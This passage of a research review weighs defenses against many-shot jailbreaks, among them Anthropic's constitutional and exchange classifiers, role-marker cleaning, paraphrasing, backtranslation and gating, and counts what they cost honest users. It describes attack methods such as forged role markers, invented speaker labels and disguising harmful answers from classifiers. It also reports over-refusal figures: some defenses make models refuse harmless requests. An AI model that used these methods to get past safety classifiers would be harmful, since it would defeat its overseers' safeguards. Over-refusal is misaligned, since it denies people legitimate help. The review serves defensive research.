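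Most of the experiments also used an opening instruction that encouraged misbehavior, so they don't show that length alone defeats a model. With a safe instruction, the models mostly kept refusing until the prompt approached its maximum length. The attack success rate also rose and fell as prompts grew, so the claim by Kim and colleagues that context length is the main factor shouldn't be taken to mean that longer prompts always work better.

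Their test of Llama-3.1-8B before instruction training suggests one reason for the surprising result. Harmful demonstrations worked better than harmless ones on that version, as one would expect. After instruction training, the model resisted harmful demonstrations better but became more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models against many-shot attacks, which may have taught them to resist harmful examples without making their refusals reliable in long prompts generally.

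*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found that a long, entirely harmless context made models less safe. In *Constitutional adapters*, a safety system prompt became less effective as the researchers added harmless text before the attack, and eventually did worse than no system prompt. Defenses that changed the model's activations at every token remained effective.

A detector may therefore find nothing harmful in the examples. Only the target request, and perhaps an accompanying instruction, will be harmful, and these may be a tiny fraction of the prompt. Most guards in *LongGuard* did worst in this situation. Against the attack of Shah and colleagues, the six guards flagged an average of 65% of prompts when Chen, Wu and Hu gave them the whole text, and 81% with piecewise scoring.

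Kim and colleagues conclude that their results expose fundamental limitations of input-based safety filters. That conclusion seems too strong for classifiers that read the target request, because the request is still plainly harmful. Kim and colleagues didn't put such a classifier in front of their models, so their experiments can't show that it would fail.

Prompt length alone is a poor sign of an attack. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat application, and found that the average input was about 19,300 tokens. An attack with roughly 155 demonstrations is the same length, so a filter that blocked long prompts would also block much normal use.

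### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's system checks both the prompt and the answer. Sharma and colleagues call the classifiers constitutional because their training data comes from a constitution, a written list of forbidden and permitted topics. The training works as follows:

1. People write the list. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include producing certain chemicals, and the permitted ones include household chemicals and school chemistry.
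2. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers on all these topics, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software produces variations by translating and paraphrasing the text and by applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination.
4. The developers fine-tune the classifiers on the results, along with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples based on permitted topics, the classifiers became much worse at detecting attacks, even though the pool of harmless text was still there. The written list makes the system easy to extend, since a new kind of harm requires new rules and training data but no change to the main model.

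The output classifier reads the answer as the main model produces it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the software stops the answer if that estimate gets too high. This classifier doesn't receive the prompt, so harmful demonstrations can't influence it directly. Sharma and colleagues say that such output checks mitigate many-shot attacks for which ordinary safety training is not enough. The input classifier blocks prompts that ask for an answer in code, which the output classifier might not understand.

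The first of the two main versions tested was a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With only its ordinary safety training, the model had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 14% on a random tenth of the prompts that human testers had written to attack it. Adding the input classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

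The second version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. Against 5,681 automated attacks that used techniques absent from its training data, it lowered the ASR from 86% to less than 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. The classifiers interfered much more with specialist work, wrongly flagging 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% in a more general test.

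Sharma and colleagues list the paper by Anil and colleagues as one source of their attack techniques, so their automated tests probably included many-shot attacks. They don't report how many tests used harmful demonstrations, how long those prompts were, or what share succeeded. Human testers tried attacks with a few examples, and many-shot attacks were not among the successful strategies. This is encouraging, but the testers may have preferred other methods.

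### The 2026 successor

Attackers had learned to make harmful answers look innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt, so Cunningham and colleagues switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the answer as it is generated. To limit computation, they put a lighter check in front of it.

In the final system, a probe on the main model's activations monitors every exchange. It smooths its scores over neighboring tokens, so one odd token can't trigger a refusal. If the smoothed score is high enough, the software sends the exchange to a separate classifier and combines the two results, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In production traffic, about 5.5% of exchanges went to the separate classifier.

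| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less computation than the first. If the first added about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final one would add less than 1% to the computation needed to run the main model. The refusal rate fell from 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design to 0.05% in the final system, a smaller improvement than their comparison with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper suggests. Both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

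On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the best probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, close to that of a classifier that uses much more compute. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In a separate campaign, human attackers found serious vulnerabilities less often in the final system than in the other three.

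None of the published results isolates many-shot attacks. The probe tests also cut every exchange to 20,000 tokens, enough for about 160 demonstrations, while the longest attacks by Anil and colleagues used far more text. The new exchange classifier has to read every forged turn in the prompt, even when there are hundreds, so it loses the protection that the old output classifier had because it never read the prompt. Anthropic's specialized training may prevent the failures that *LongGuard* found in open guards, but confirming that would require a test on long many-shot prompts.

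### What companies have deployed

Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured the 0.05% refusal rate from December 2025 to January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the system scored real traffic without affecting users. OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A fast classifier first checks whether content concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the content the first one flags.

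These systems concentrate on a few catastrophic risks, so even if they worked perfectly, they could miss a many-shot prompt that leads a model to insult people or help with fraud. Anthropic has considered the wider problem. When Anil and colleagues announced their findings in 2024, they said that the company had already put some mitigations in place and was watching for variations that might evade detection. They didn't publish a detection rate for those mitigations.

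## Can the prompt be cleaned or rewritten instead of blocked?

When a classifier blocks a prompt, the user gets no answer, even if the prompt was harmless. If the software removes or rewrites the suspicious part instead, the model can still answer the rest. The best evidence that this works against harmful demonstrations comes from one small model, where preventing attackers from using the real role markers stopped nearly every attack with up to 48 examples in three of four tests. Researchers have tested most other rewriting methods only on short jailbreak prompts.

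Chen and colleagues motivate SafeEnd by assuming that a defender can't filter or alter the attacker's text. But the company hosting the model could technically do both, because it handles the text before it reaches the model.

### Removing forged role markers

A user who can type the special markers that divide a chat prompt into turns can make invented replies look like the model's own. Cleaning deletes these markers from user text or escapes them by encoding them as ordinary characters.

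Suppose a student pastes in a Spanish vocabulary drill that ends with the word "cheese". Before cleaning, markers make "pan" and "leche" look like answers the assistant gave earlier. After cleaning, the whole drill is one message from the student, and the model can still reply "queso".

Cleaning only helps with dialogue pasted into the user's turn. It doesn't affect assistant turns that a developer submits through an API, because those turns have genuine markers.

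Cleaning is doubtful mainly because the attack doesn't depend on the real markers. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". In their insult test, these changes shifted the intercept but not the slope, so cleaning at best delays the effect of the examples. Even a delay isn't certain, because the new formats seemed to make the attack stronger. Anil and colleagues suggest this may be because the formats differed from those used in safety training.

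The researchers also tested how the model handles unfamiliar speaker labels. From 1,000 ordinary conversations, they computed the average difference between the model's internal activations at the user marker and at the assistant marker. They then replaced the markers in 100 other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at "banana" and "orange" came to differ in the same direction as those at the real markers, because the model had inferred from the dialogue which word stood for which speaker.

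A model may not need role markers to infer the role of a piece of text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to estimate which role a model assigns to each piece of text. In one conversation, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the role markers present and 83% with all of them removed. The paper reports similar results for other roles. Writing style was enough to identify the speaker, and rewording the text weakened the effect, so paraphrasing is worth considering as well as cleaning.

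### Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments

Ackerman and Panickssery present their results as contradicting those of Anil and colleagues. They assumed, without running a cleaning program, that the host removes the real markers and that the attacker has responded by inventing new ones. For each prompt, the researchers chose these new markers at random from a set of plausible-looking labels. They did not test the simpler case of an unprepared attacker, whose examples would lose their labels.

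They attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 target requests from each of four sets, three of harmful questions and one of insults. They repeated the attacks on a version fine-tuned to resist them. Half of its many-shot training examples used the standard markers and half used invented labels inside the user's turn. The table shows the percentage of answers rated appropriate, averaged over two judges. The attacks used 28 demonstrations for the third set of questions and 48 for the other sets.

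| Attack | No defense | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 55 | 99 | 98 | 97.5 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78.5 | 100 | 96 | 99.5 |
| Insults | 3.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

Cleaning alone worked as well as fine-tuning on the harmful questions but much worse on the insults. With only four rude examples, cleaning made no clear difference. With invented labels, one judge rated 49% of answers appropriate and the other 60%. With the real markers, both rated 58% appropriate.

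On the insults, the slope was −0.013 with or without cleaning, so extra examples helped the attacker just as much. This agrees with the format test by Anil and colleagues, which also used insults. On the three sets of harmful questions, cleaning made the slope significantly flatter, but it remained negative, at −0.022, −0.003 and −0.007. The disagreement about cleaning is therefore about the harmful questions, for which Anil and colleagues didn't report a format test.

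Combining cleaning with fine-tuning gave slightly positive slopes on three of the four sets. On the first set of harmful questions, the slope was −0.013, about the same as with fine-tuning alone. Ackerman and Panickssery call the combination the most effective defense, but the judges' ratings barely show an advantage, because fine-tuning alone already scored at least 96% everywhere. The advantage appears mainly in the probabilities of harmful answers, and is small there too.

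There are two reasons to expect cleaning alone to do worse in other settings. First, Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model resisted the cleaned attacks partly because it couldn't make sense of the invented labels. A more capable model probably could, as Claude 2.0 did with "banana" and "orange". Second, the margin was thin. For the first set of harmful questions, they estimate that jailbreaks begin once the average negative log-probability per token of a harmful answer falls to about 1.0. With cleaning alone, the average was already slightly below 1.0 at 48 examples, even though the judges still rated 99% of the answers appropriate.

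Longer attacks would have been a better test, and they should be possible, since Chen and colleagues attacked the same model with 256 demonstrations.

Their checks on ordinary ability were fairly thorough:

- On 200 harmless requests that look harmful, the fine-tuned model refused significantly less often than the original, and it still refused 200 truly harmful ones at least as reliably.
- On the task of working out a rule from up to 64 examples, the two models performed essentially the same.
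- On MT-Bench, the fine-tuned model scored 7.73 out of ten and the original 7.85, which is well within chance.
- In side-by-side comparisons of ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answer 52 to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18 to 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style, since the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

These checks all compare the fine-tuned model with the original, but they don't measure how cleaning affects benign prompts, such as a programmer's question about the markers.

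### Paraphrasing the prompt

In a paraphrase defense, a second language model restates the user's prompt, and the main model answers the restatement. The vocabulary drill might become "What is the Spanish word for cheese?" This keeps the request but drops the examples that showed the student wanted a one-word answer. In a many-shot attack, paraphrasing would ideally leave only a plain harmful request, which the main model would refuse.

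*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) tested paraphrasing against optimized suffixes, with ChatGPT as the paraphraser. On Vicuna-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. On Alpaca-7B, it fell only from 96% to 88%, because that model complied with 95% of plain harmful requests. Paraphrasing can therefore restore only the refusals that a model has already learned.

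Paraphrasing also lowered scores on ordinary instructions by about 10 to 15%, partly because ChatGPT sometimes answered the instruction instead of restating it. Jain and colleagues suspected that the loss would be worse for prompts that use in-context learning. This is very likely with their settings, which limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens. One harmful demonstration averages about 125 tokens, so a paraphrase of a many-shot prompt would have to drop nearly all the examples, harmful or harmless.

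Paraphrasing does much less against attacks in ordinary language. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) had Mistral-7B paraphrase 300 harmful prompts from HarmBench. The attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it fell only from 34.0% to 31.3%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. They point out that paraphrasing leaves a request in ordinary language largely intact.

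Spotlighting, which is closer to marker cleaning, did better in the same test. It wraps the user's whole message in delimiters and tells the model to treat everything inside as data. This lowered the ASR to 7.0% on Llama and 20.3% on Qwen without changing the user's words. Neither method was tested on many-shot prompts.

Bayoumi and colleagues first tried to spare honest users by applying paraphrasing and spotlighting only to prompts that a classifier had flagged. The classifier labeled 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. They then dropped the classifier and applied their final defense, which no longer included paraphrasing, to every prompt.

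Two cruder kinds of rewriting have faced many-shot attacks, and both did poorly. Retokenization splits words into smaller pieces than usual, for instance "studying" into "study" and "ing". SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt with random character changes and refuses if the model refuses most of them. *PANDAS* (2025) reports these ASRs, in percent, for standard many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 harmful requests:

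| Defense | 8 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 48 | 42 |
| Retokenization | 6 | 52 | 52 |
| SmoothLLM | 0 | 38 | 42 |

Each request counts for two percentage points here, so only large differences would mean much. SmoothLLM may have helped a little at 64 shots, but it made no difference at 128. This is expected, because scrambled spelling can break a carefully optimized string but leaves a long series of questions and answers recognizable. A paraphrase that removes the examples might do much better, but nobody seems to have published a test on many-shot prompts. The paraphraser would also have to read the whole attack, and the demonstrations might take over its output, as they did with one of the guard models in the *LongGuard* tests.

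### Inferring the request from a draft answer

A draft answer can reveal what a disguised prompt was asking for. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, use this in the following procedure:

1. The main model drafts an answer to the original prompt. If the draft is a refusal, the user gets a standard refusal.
2. Otherwise, a second model reads only the draft and guesses the request behind it. If several requests are possible, it gives the most harmful one.
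3. The main model receives the guessed request on its own. If it refuses, the user gets the standard refusal. If it answers, the user gets the original draft.

For the vocabulary drill, the draft is "queso" and the guess might be "Translate 'cheese' into Spanish." The model has no reason to refuse that request, so the student gets "queso", in the format shown in the examples. Unlike paraphrasing, this method lets honest users keep the benefit of their examples.

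A bad guess could still cause a needless refusal. To reduce this risk, Wang, Bai and colleagues measure how well the guess explains the first N tokens of the draft:

ℓ = (1/N)·Σ log P(draft token | guessed request, earlier draft tokens)

If ℓ is below −2, the system ignores the guess and returns the draft. A value of −2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. On Vicuna-13B, this check raised the MT-Bench score from 6.11 to 6.34, compared with 6.80 for the undefended model.

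The table gives the ASR, in percent, for PAIR attacks on 50 harmful requests, prepared without knowledge of the defense. The scoring favors the defenses because an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the maximum harmfulness rating of ten.

| Model | No defense | Paraphrase | SmoothLLM | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64 | 22 | 30 | 12 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 36 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
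| Vicuna-13B | 92 | 20 | 24 | 6 |

The defense increased the average response time on ordinary questions from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognize a refusal, reduced this to 50 seconds.

Wang, Bai and colleagues didn't test many-shot attacks. Their nearest test used a fixed attack prefix with a few examples, one of ten prefixes that backtranslation stopped more than 90% of the time on Vicuna. There is good reason to expect backtranslation to work on longer attacks too, because the model's second decision depends only on the guessed request, so 256 harmful demonstrations can influence it only through the draft. The likelihood check could be a weakness, though. If the demonstrations teach the model to answer in an unusual style, the guessed request may not explain the draft well, and the system would then return the draft without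 using the guess.

### Dropping examples or limiting the prompt's length

The simplest way to weaken a many-shot attack is to remove some of the examples. If the software kept only the last few, the vocabulary drill might shrink from 200 words to eight, and the model could still translate "cheese". No published test seems to apply such a rule to full-length attacks, or to shorten each example. But Anil and colleagues measured attacks of different lengths on Claude 2.0, and their results give a rough idea of what a limit would achieve. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

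| Type of request | 8 shots | 32 shots | 128 shots | 205 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or hateful | 0.4 | 3.9 | 28.9 | 39.1 |
| Deception | 1.2 | 18.4 | 51.2 | 72.7 |
| Discrimination | 0.8 | 8.2 | 64.5 | 67.6 |
| Illegal or regulated content | 0.0 | 11.7 | 39.8 | 57.4 |

A limit of eight examples would have stopped nearly all of these attacks. It would have done much less against insults, since about eight rude examples were enough to get insulting answers more than half the time. Attackers can also succeed with shorter prompts by combining the examples with other jailbreak techniques.

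Anil and colleagues call a limit on total length the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely. Such a limit is easier to enforce because the software doesn't have to recognize examples. But it would have to be very low, because eight demonstrations take up about 1,000 tokens and 32 about 4,000, far less than the average Claude.ai input of about 19,300.

Unlike dropping examples, a length limit would also restrict the kind of harmless filler that weakened a safety system prompt in *Constitutional adapters*. That paper cites earlier evidence that models attend less to system prompts as a dialogue gets longer.

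Limiting the number of examples in a prompt could also make cleaning more useful. If cleaning raises the number of examples an attack needs from 64 to 256, a limit of 128 examples would stop the attack. But this requires cleaning to raise the intercept, and the format changes that Anil and colleagues tried seemed to lower it.

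## What do these defenses cost people who use examples legitimately?

The best-known prompt defenses usually interfere little with short, ordinary prompts. SafeEnd, which adds one refusal after the user's request, raised refusals of harmless requests by at most 1.6 percentage points and lowered benchmark scores by less than one point. But the tests behind such figures mostly use single questions and long documents. They don't include long sets of legitimate examples, the prompts that most resemble a many-shot attack.

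A moderator at a social media company might give a model 200 user comments, each labeled "abusive" or "acceptable", and ask it to label one more. A defense could make the model refuse. It could also make the model less accurate, because the text it adds to the prompt competes with the 200 examples. A classifier could mistake the whole set for an attack, since many of the comments are threats and slurs. Even a defense that causes none of these problems uses some time and tokens.

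### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers often measure over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless requests whose wording resembles that of dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd on it and on OKTest, another set of harmless questions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SafeEnd raised refusals from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refusals rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on XSTest and doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% on OKTest. With MUSE, a defense that fine-tunes the model, Llama refused 28.0% of XSTest requests. Chen and colleagues didn't run ICD in this comparison, although their version of it puts ten refusals in every prompt.

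In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did test ICD this way, along with ten other defenses, on six open-weight models. They used XSTest and ordinary questions from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and had GPT-4o-mini classify the responses. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that three of the models fully refused.

| Model and test | No defense | ICD | Self-Reminder | Perplexity filter |
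|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Open Assistant | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 43.3 |
| Mistral-7B, XSTest | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 11.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, Open Assistant | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 44.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, XSTest | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, Open Assistant | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, XSTest | 8.0 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 18.4 |

ICD raised refusals in five of these six rows, but by less than three points. It had a larger effect on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where XSTest refusals rose from 6.8% to 11.7%. The rates differ by multiples of about 0.4 points, which suggests around 250 prompts per test, so a two-point rise is about five more refusals. ICD probably causes some over-refusal, contrary to Wei and colleagues' conclusion, but not much on prompts this short.

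Written reminders are less predictable. Self-Reminder lowered XSTest refusals on Qwen2-7B from 8.0% to 2.4% but raised them on Llama-3.1-8B from 4.8% to 11.7%. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested it on diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Self-Reminder caused refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, but it raised the XSTest refusal rate by 8.3 points from a starting rate of 12.2%. A developer who checked only the ordinary benchmarks would have missed this increase. CWD could have a similar unnoticed problem, since Anil and colleagues didn't test it on harmless prompts.

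The perplexity filter blocked more than 40% of ordinary questions. The rate varied little between models, as expected, since the filter doesn't use the main model to assess prompts. Benchmark scores, however, were almost unchanged. On Llama, accuracy on school mathematics was 81% with and without the filter. The difference probably arises because benchmark questions are carefully edited, while real users type fragments and misspellings to which a language model assigns low probability. Zhang, Chen and colleagues recommend the filter as a default for general-purpose assistants because it preserves accuracy, but this recommendation is hard to reconcile with their own refusal figures.

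### When added text makes answers worse

Chen and colleagues measured SafeEnd's effect on four models with seven benchmarks, two of which use long documents. All 28 scores fell, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. ICD lowered scores somewhat more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. On GPQA's science questions, GPT-4o scored 63.5 with no defense, 63.2 with SafeEnd and 62.0 with ICD. It is a little surprising that no score rose, since chance should have raised at least a few when the losses were this small.

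ICD's average effect on accuracy can hide a large drop in one subject. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found almost no change in school mathematics or law, but accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 36%. On Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, accuracy on the same questions changed by less than one percentage point. The health questions came from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Chen and colleagues also used MMLU-Pro, but only its scientific, technical and economic subjects, so they could not have seen this drop. Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't report whether the lost answers were refusals or mistakes, which would matter to a hospital planning to use ICD with this model.

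Models that accept images seem to lose more performance when examples are added. Zhang and colleagues inserted eight benign demonstrations, each a picture and a question with a safe response, into every prompt of several benchmarks. The average score of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B fell from 79.1 to 76.8, and its score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, fell from 79.0 to 75.6. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B lost 3.1 points on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to an overloaded context, but the examples' content also matters. With five examples, the 30-billion-parameter model lost 1.5 points when the images carried adversarial alterations and only 0.5 when they were ordinary images with refusals, as in ICD.

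People often provide examples to set the format of the answer, and some defenses disrupt that format. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' test, goal prioritization, which has the model write its thoughts about safety before it answers, lowered school-mathematics scores from 81% to 8% on Llama and from 80% to 2% on Qwen2. This was probably because the scoring software could no longer find the answer in the response, not because the models had become worse at arithmetic. The moderator would have the same problem if their software was built to read a single word and the model wrote a paragraph.

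Paraphrasing the prompt did similar damage. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those about length and format, three models that had scored between 51% and 75% scored only 18% or 19% after paraphrasing. The paraphrase probably dropped the instructions, much as it would drop most of the moderator's examples.

SafeEnd's effect on format is harder to guess. SafeEnd would add a two-sentence refusal about system security as the last example in the moderator's prompt, after 200 examples with one-word labels. The model might ignore this, or it might start writing sentences. The seven benchmarks can't show which, because none uses a long series of examples to establish a format.

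### False alarms on examples with harmful content

Some evidence suggests that detectors react to individual words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examines defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes for someone else. In both fine-tuned models and separate guard systems, refusals of harmless prompts rose by 40 to 50% when one word that often appears in attacks was added. Matched control words had no such effect. The fine-tuned models also learned to react to a task's position. When a prompt contained two harmless tasks, their refusal rate for the second was often above 50%, even though they handled it correctly on its own.

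A moderator's prompt contains hundreds of such words. In *LongGuard*, scoring the prompt in short pieces worked best for detecting many-shot attacks. This method could be especially troublesome for moderators, because nearly every piece would contain an abusive comment.

The most worrying figures for medicine and law come from LlamaGuard, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues used to check each model's answers. Llama's accuracy fell from 53% to 15% on health questions and from 31% to 9% on law, but stayed at 48% on mathematics. Mistral and Qwen2 showed the same pattern. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten choices per question, so 9% is about what guessing would give. The simplest explanation is that the guard blocked most of the medical and legal answers, although the paper doesn't confirm this. On ordinary Open Assistant questions, however, the same guard raised the three models' full-refusal rates by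 at most 1.6 percentage points. Anthropic's second-generation classifier likewise flagged few everyday conversations but 26% of difficult chemistry questions. A defense with a low average rate of false alarms can therefore still raise many for specialists.

These tests used single questions, and none used example sets from moderation, medicine or safety research. Given a whole set, a good classifier could distinguish a moderator's examples from a many-shot attack by the assistant's replies, which are just labels in the moderator's set but contain the harmful material in the attack. Safety researchers who study many-shot attacks are a harder case because their prompts are attacks. No classifier can separate them from attackers by the text alone, so the host would have to make an exception for their accounts.

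### Delay and tokens

Delay is the smallest problem with most prompt-level defenses. With a 64-shot prompt on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues measured an extra 0.05 seconds for SafeEnd and 0.3 seconds for ICD's ten examples. Their version of Goal Prioritization took an extra 7.5 seconds because it generated and ranked five responses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that defenses that make the model write more add far more overhead than those that make it read more. SmoothLLM, which has the model answer several scrambled copies of the prompt, raised delay and energy use on Llama by more than 400%.

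These defenses lengthen the input substantially only if the number of refusals has to grow with the length of the attack. Under the simple log-odds model, countering a 205-shot attack takes 196 refusals, which would more than double the length of an average Claude.ai input. CWD's warning would lengthen it by less than 1%.

### Applying the defense only to risky prompts

Gating should spare most honest users these costs. In the version of Zhang and colleagues, a detector gives each prompt a score u between 0 and 1, and the software compares it with a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂:

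- If u is below τ₁, the prompt goes to the model unchanged.
- If u lies between τ₁ and τ₂, the software inserts five benign demonstrations after the user's own examples and immediately before the target request.
- If u is above τ₂, the software may refuse without consulting the model.

Zhang and colleagues chose not to delete suspicious examples, because deletion could destroy what an honest user was trying to teach the model.

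They learned the two thresholds from data by minimizing

L = L_util + μ·L_rob

L_util is the defended model's average loss on harmless questions, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. L_rob is the same kind of loss for safe responses to harmful prompts, and μ sets how much safety counts relative to usefulness. A hard threshold gives the training procedure nothing to adjust gradually, so during training they replaced it with a smooth gate:

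g(u) = σ(κ(u − τ₁))·σ(κ(τ₂ − u))

Here σ is again the sigmoid, and κ, set to 10, controls how sharp the edges are. The gate is close to 1 when u is well inside the two thresholds and close to 0 when it is well outside. In use, the software goes back to hard thresholds.

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B. It reports the attack success rate (ASR) for static text attacks on SafetyBench and the average utility over eight image-understanding benchmarks.

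| Defense | ASR (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 72.1 |
| ICD | 41.0 | 71.6 |
| Benign examples in every prompt | 36.5 | 70.3 |
| Gated | 24.4 | 71.5 |

The gated defense has the lowest ASR and recovers two thirds of the utility lost by inserting examples in every prompt. It doesn't beat plain ICD on utility on this model, but on four others it lost only 0.2 or 0.3 points, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for ICD. The result also depends on μ, which is 0.7 in the table. With μ = 1.0, the ASR fell a little further, to 22.1%, but utility dropped to 70.1, slightly below the utility when examples are inserted in every prompt.

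Gating can't fully explain the low ASR. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without outright refusals, and the ASR was 30.1%, 6 points lower than when examples were inserted in every prompt. But gating only limits which prompts get the examples, which shouldn't stop more attacks unless the examples or their position also differed. The further drop to 24.4% came from outright refusals, which the detector applied to 21.5% of the harmful prompts. So the table is good evidence for the complete system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of gating.

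The gate may have inserted examples into harmless prompts far more often than the detector's error rates suggest. If inserted examples hurt every benchmark question equally, a loss of 0.6 points instead of 1.8 would mean that the gate inserted them into about a third of the harmless prompts. In a separate test, the detector wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs with a cutoff of 0.5 and 9.1% with a cutoff of 0.4. Perhaps the system refused a few benchmark questions outright, which would lower the score much more per question, or perhaps the difference is noise. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the gate sorted harmless prompts, though they do for harmful ones.

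The detector's training data also give little reason to trust it with the moderator's prompt. It was trained on 520 harmful inputs written by GPT-5 and 520 harmless ones from a set of questions about photographs, so it could do well on them just by recognizing unpleasant topics. It is also built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The standard version of CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, which is shorter than one typical harmful demonstration, so the detector may process very little of a long example set, whether honest or not.

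The method is fairly quick, raising the response time of Qwen3-VL-8B from 1.34 to 1.52 seconds. The relative increase was smaller for the largest model.

### Why most flagged prompts would be harmless

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest users. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. It then flags 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless prompts. In general, if π is the share of prompts that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are attacks is

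πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

which here is 95/5,095, or about 1.9%. For half the flags to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless prompt in 10,000.

A test set with as many attacks as harmless prompts doesn't show how far false alarms outnumber caught attacks when attacks are rare. Zhang and colleagues' detector was 97.2% accurate on such a set, with 2.4% false alarms and 3.3% of attacks missed. In the million-prompt example, it would flag about 24,000 harmless prompts while catching 97 attacks, so about one flag in 250 would be correct. Even at the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newest system, there would be about 500 false alarms for every 100 attacks.

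The harm from these false positives depends on what the software does with a flagged prompt. Blocking 5,000 honest people is a serious harm. If the software only adds a refusal example, most of them may never notice, which is the best argument for gated insertion over gated blocking. The operator can then use a sensitive detector, because each mistake does little harm. The argument is weaker for Zhang and colleagues' full system, which also refuses prompts above the upper threshold.

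False alarms also affect some people far more than others. Suppose that 10,000 of the million prompts come from moderators and similar professionals, and that the detector flags 30% of these. They account for 3,000 of the 5,000 false alarms, while everyone else has a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. The overall rate is still 0.5%, which doesn't show how often the professionals are flagged. If the detector reacts to their usual subject matter, it will flag the same people every day.

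### The test nobody has reported

None of the four papers (Wei et al.; Chen et al.; Zhang et al.; Zhang, Chen et al.) reports accuracy with a prompt-level defense switched on for a task that depends on dozens or hundreds of the user's own examples, so the drawback most specific to many-shot defenses is unmeasured. The gap is especially odd in the work on gating, since Zhang et al. name preserving in-context learning as a main design goal.

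Ackerman and Panickssery's rule-finding task came closest to measuring the effect on legitimate use of examples, but they didn't use it to test marker cleaning. Cleaning may well have little effect on most people, because they note that users normally put all their examples in one message, which has no role markers to remove. There is no similar reason to be confident about SafeEnd, ICD and CWD.

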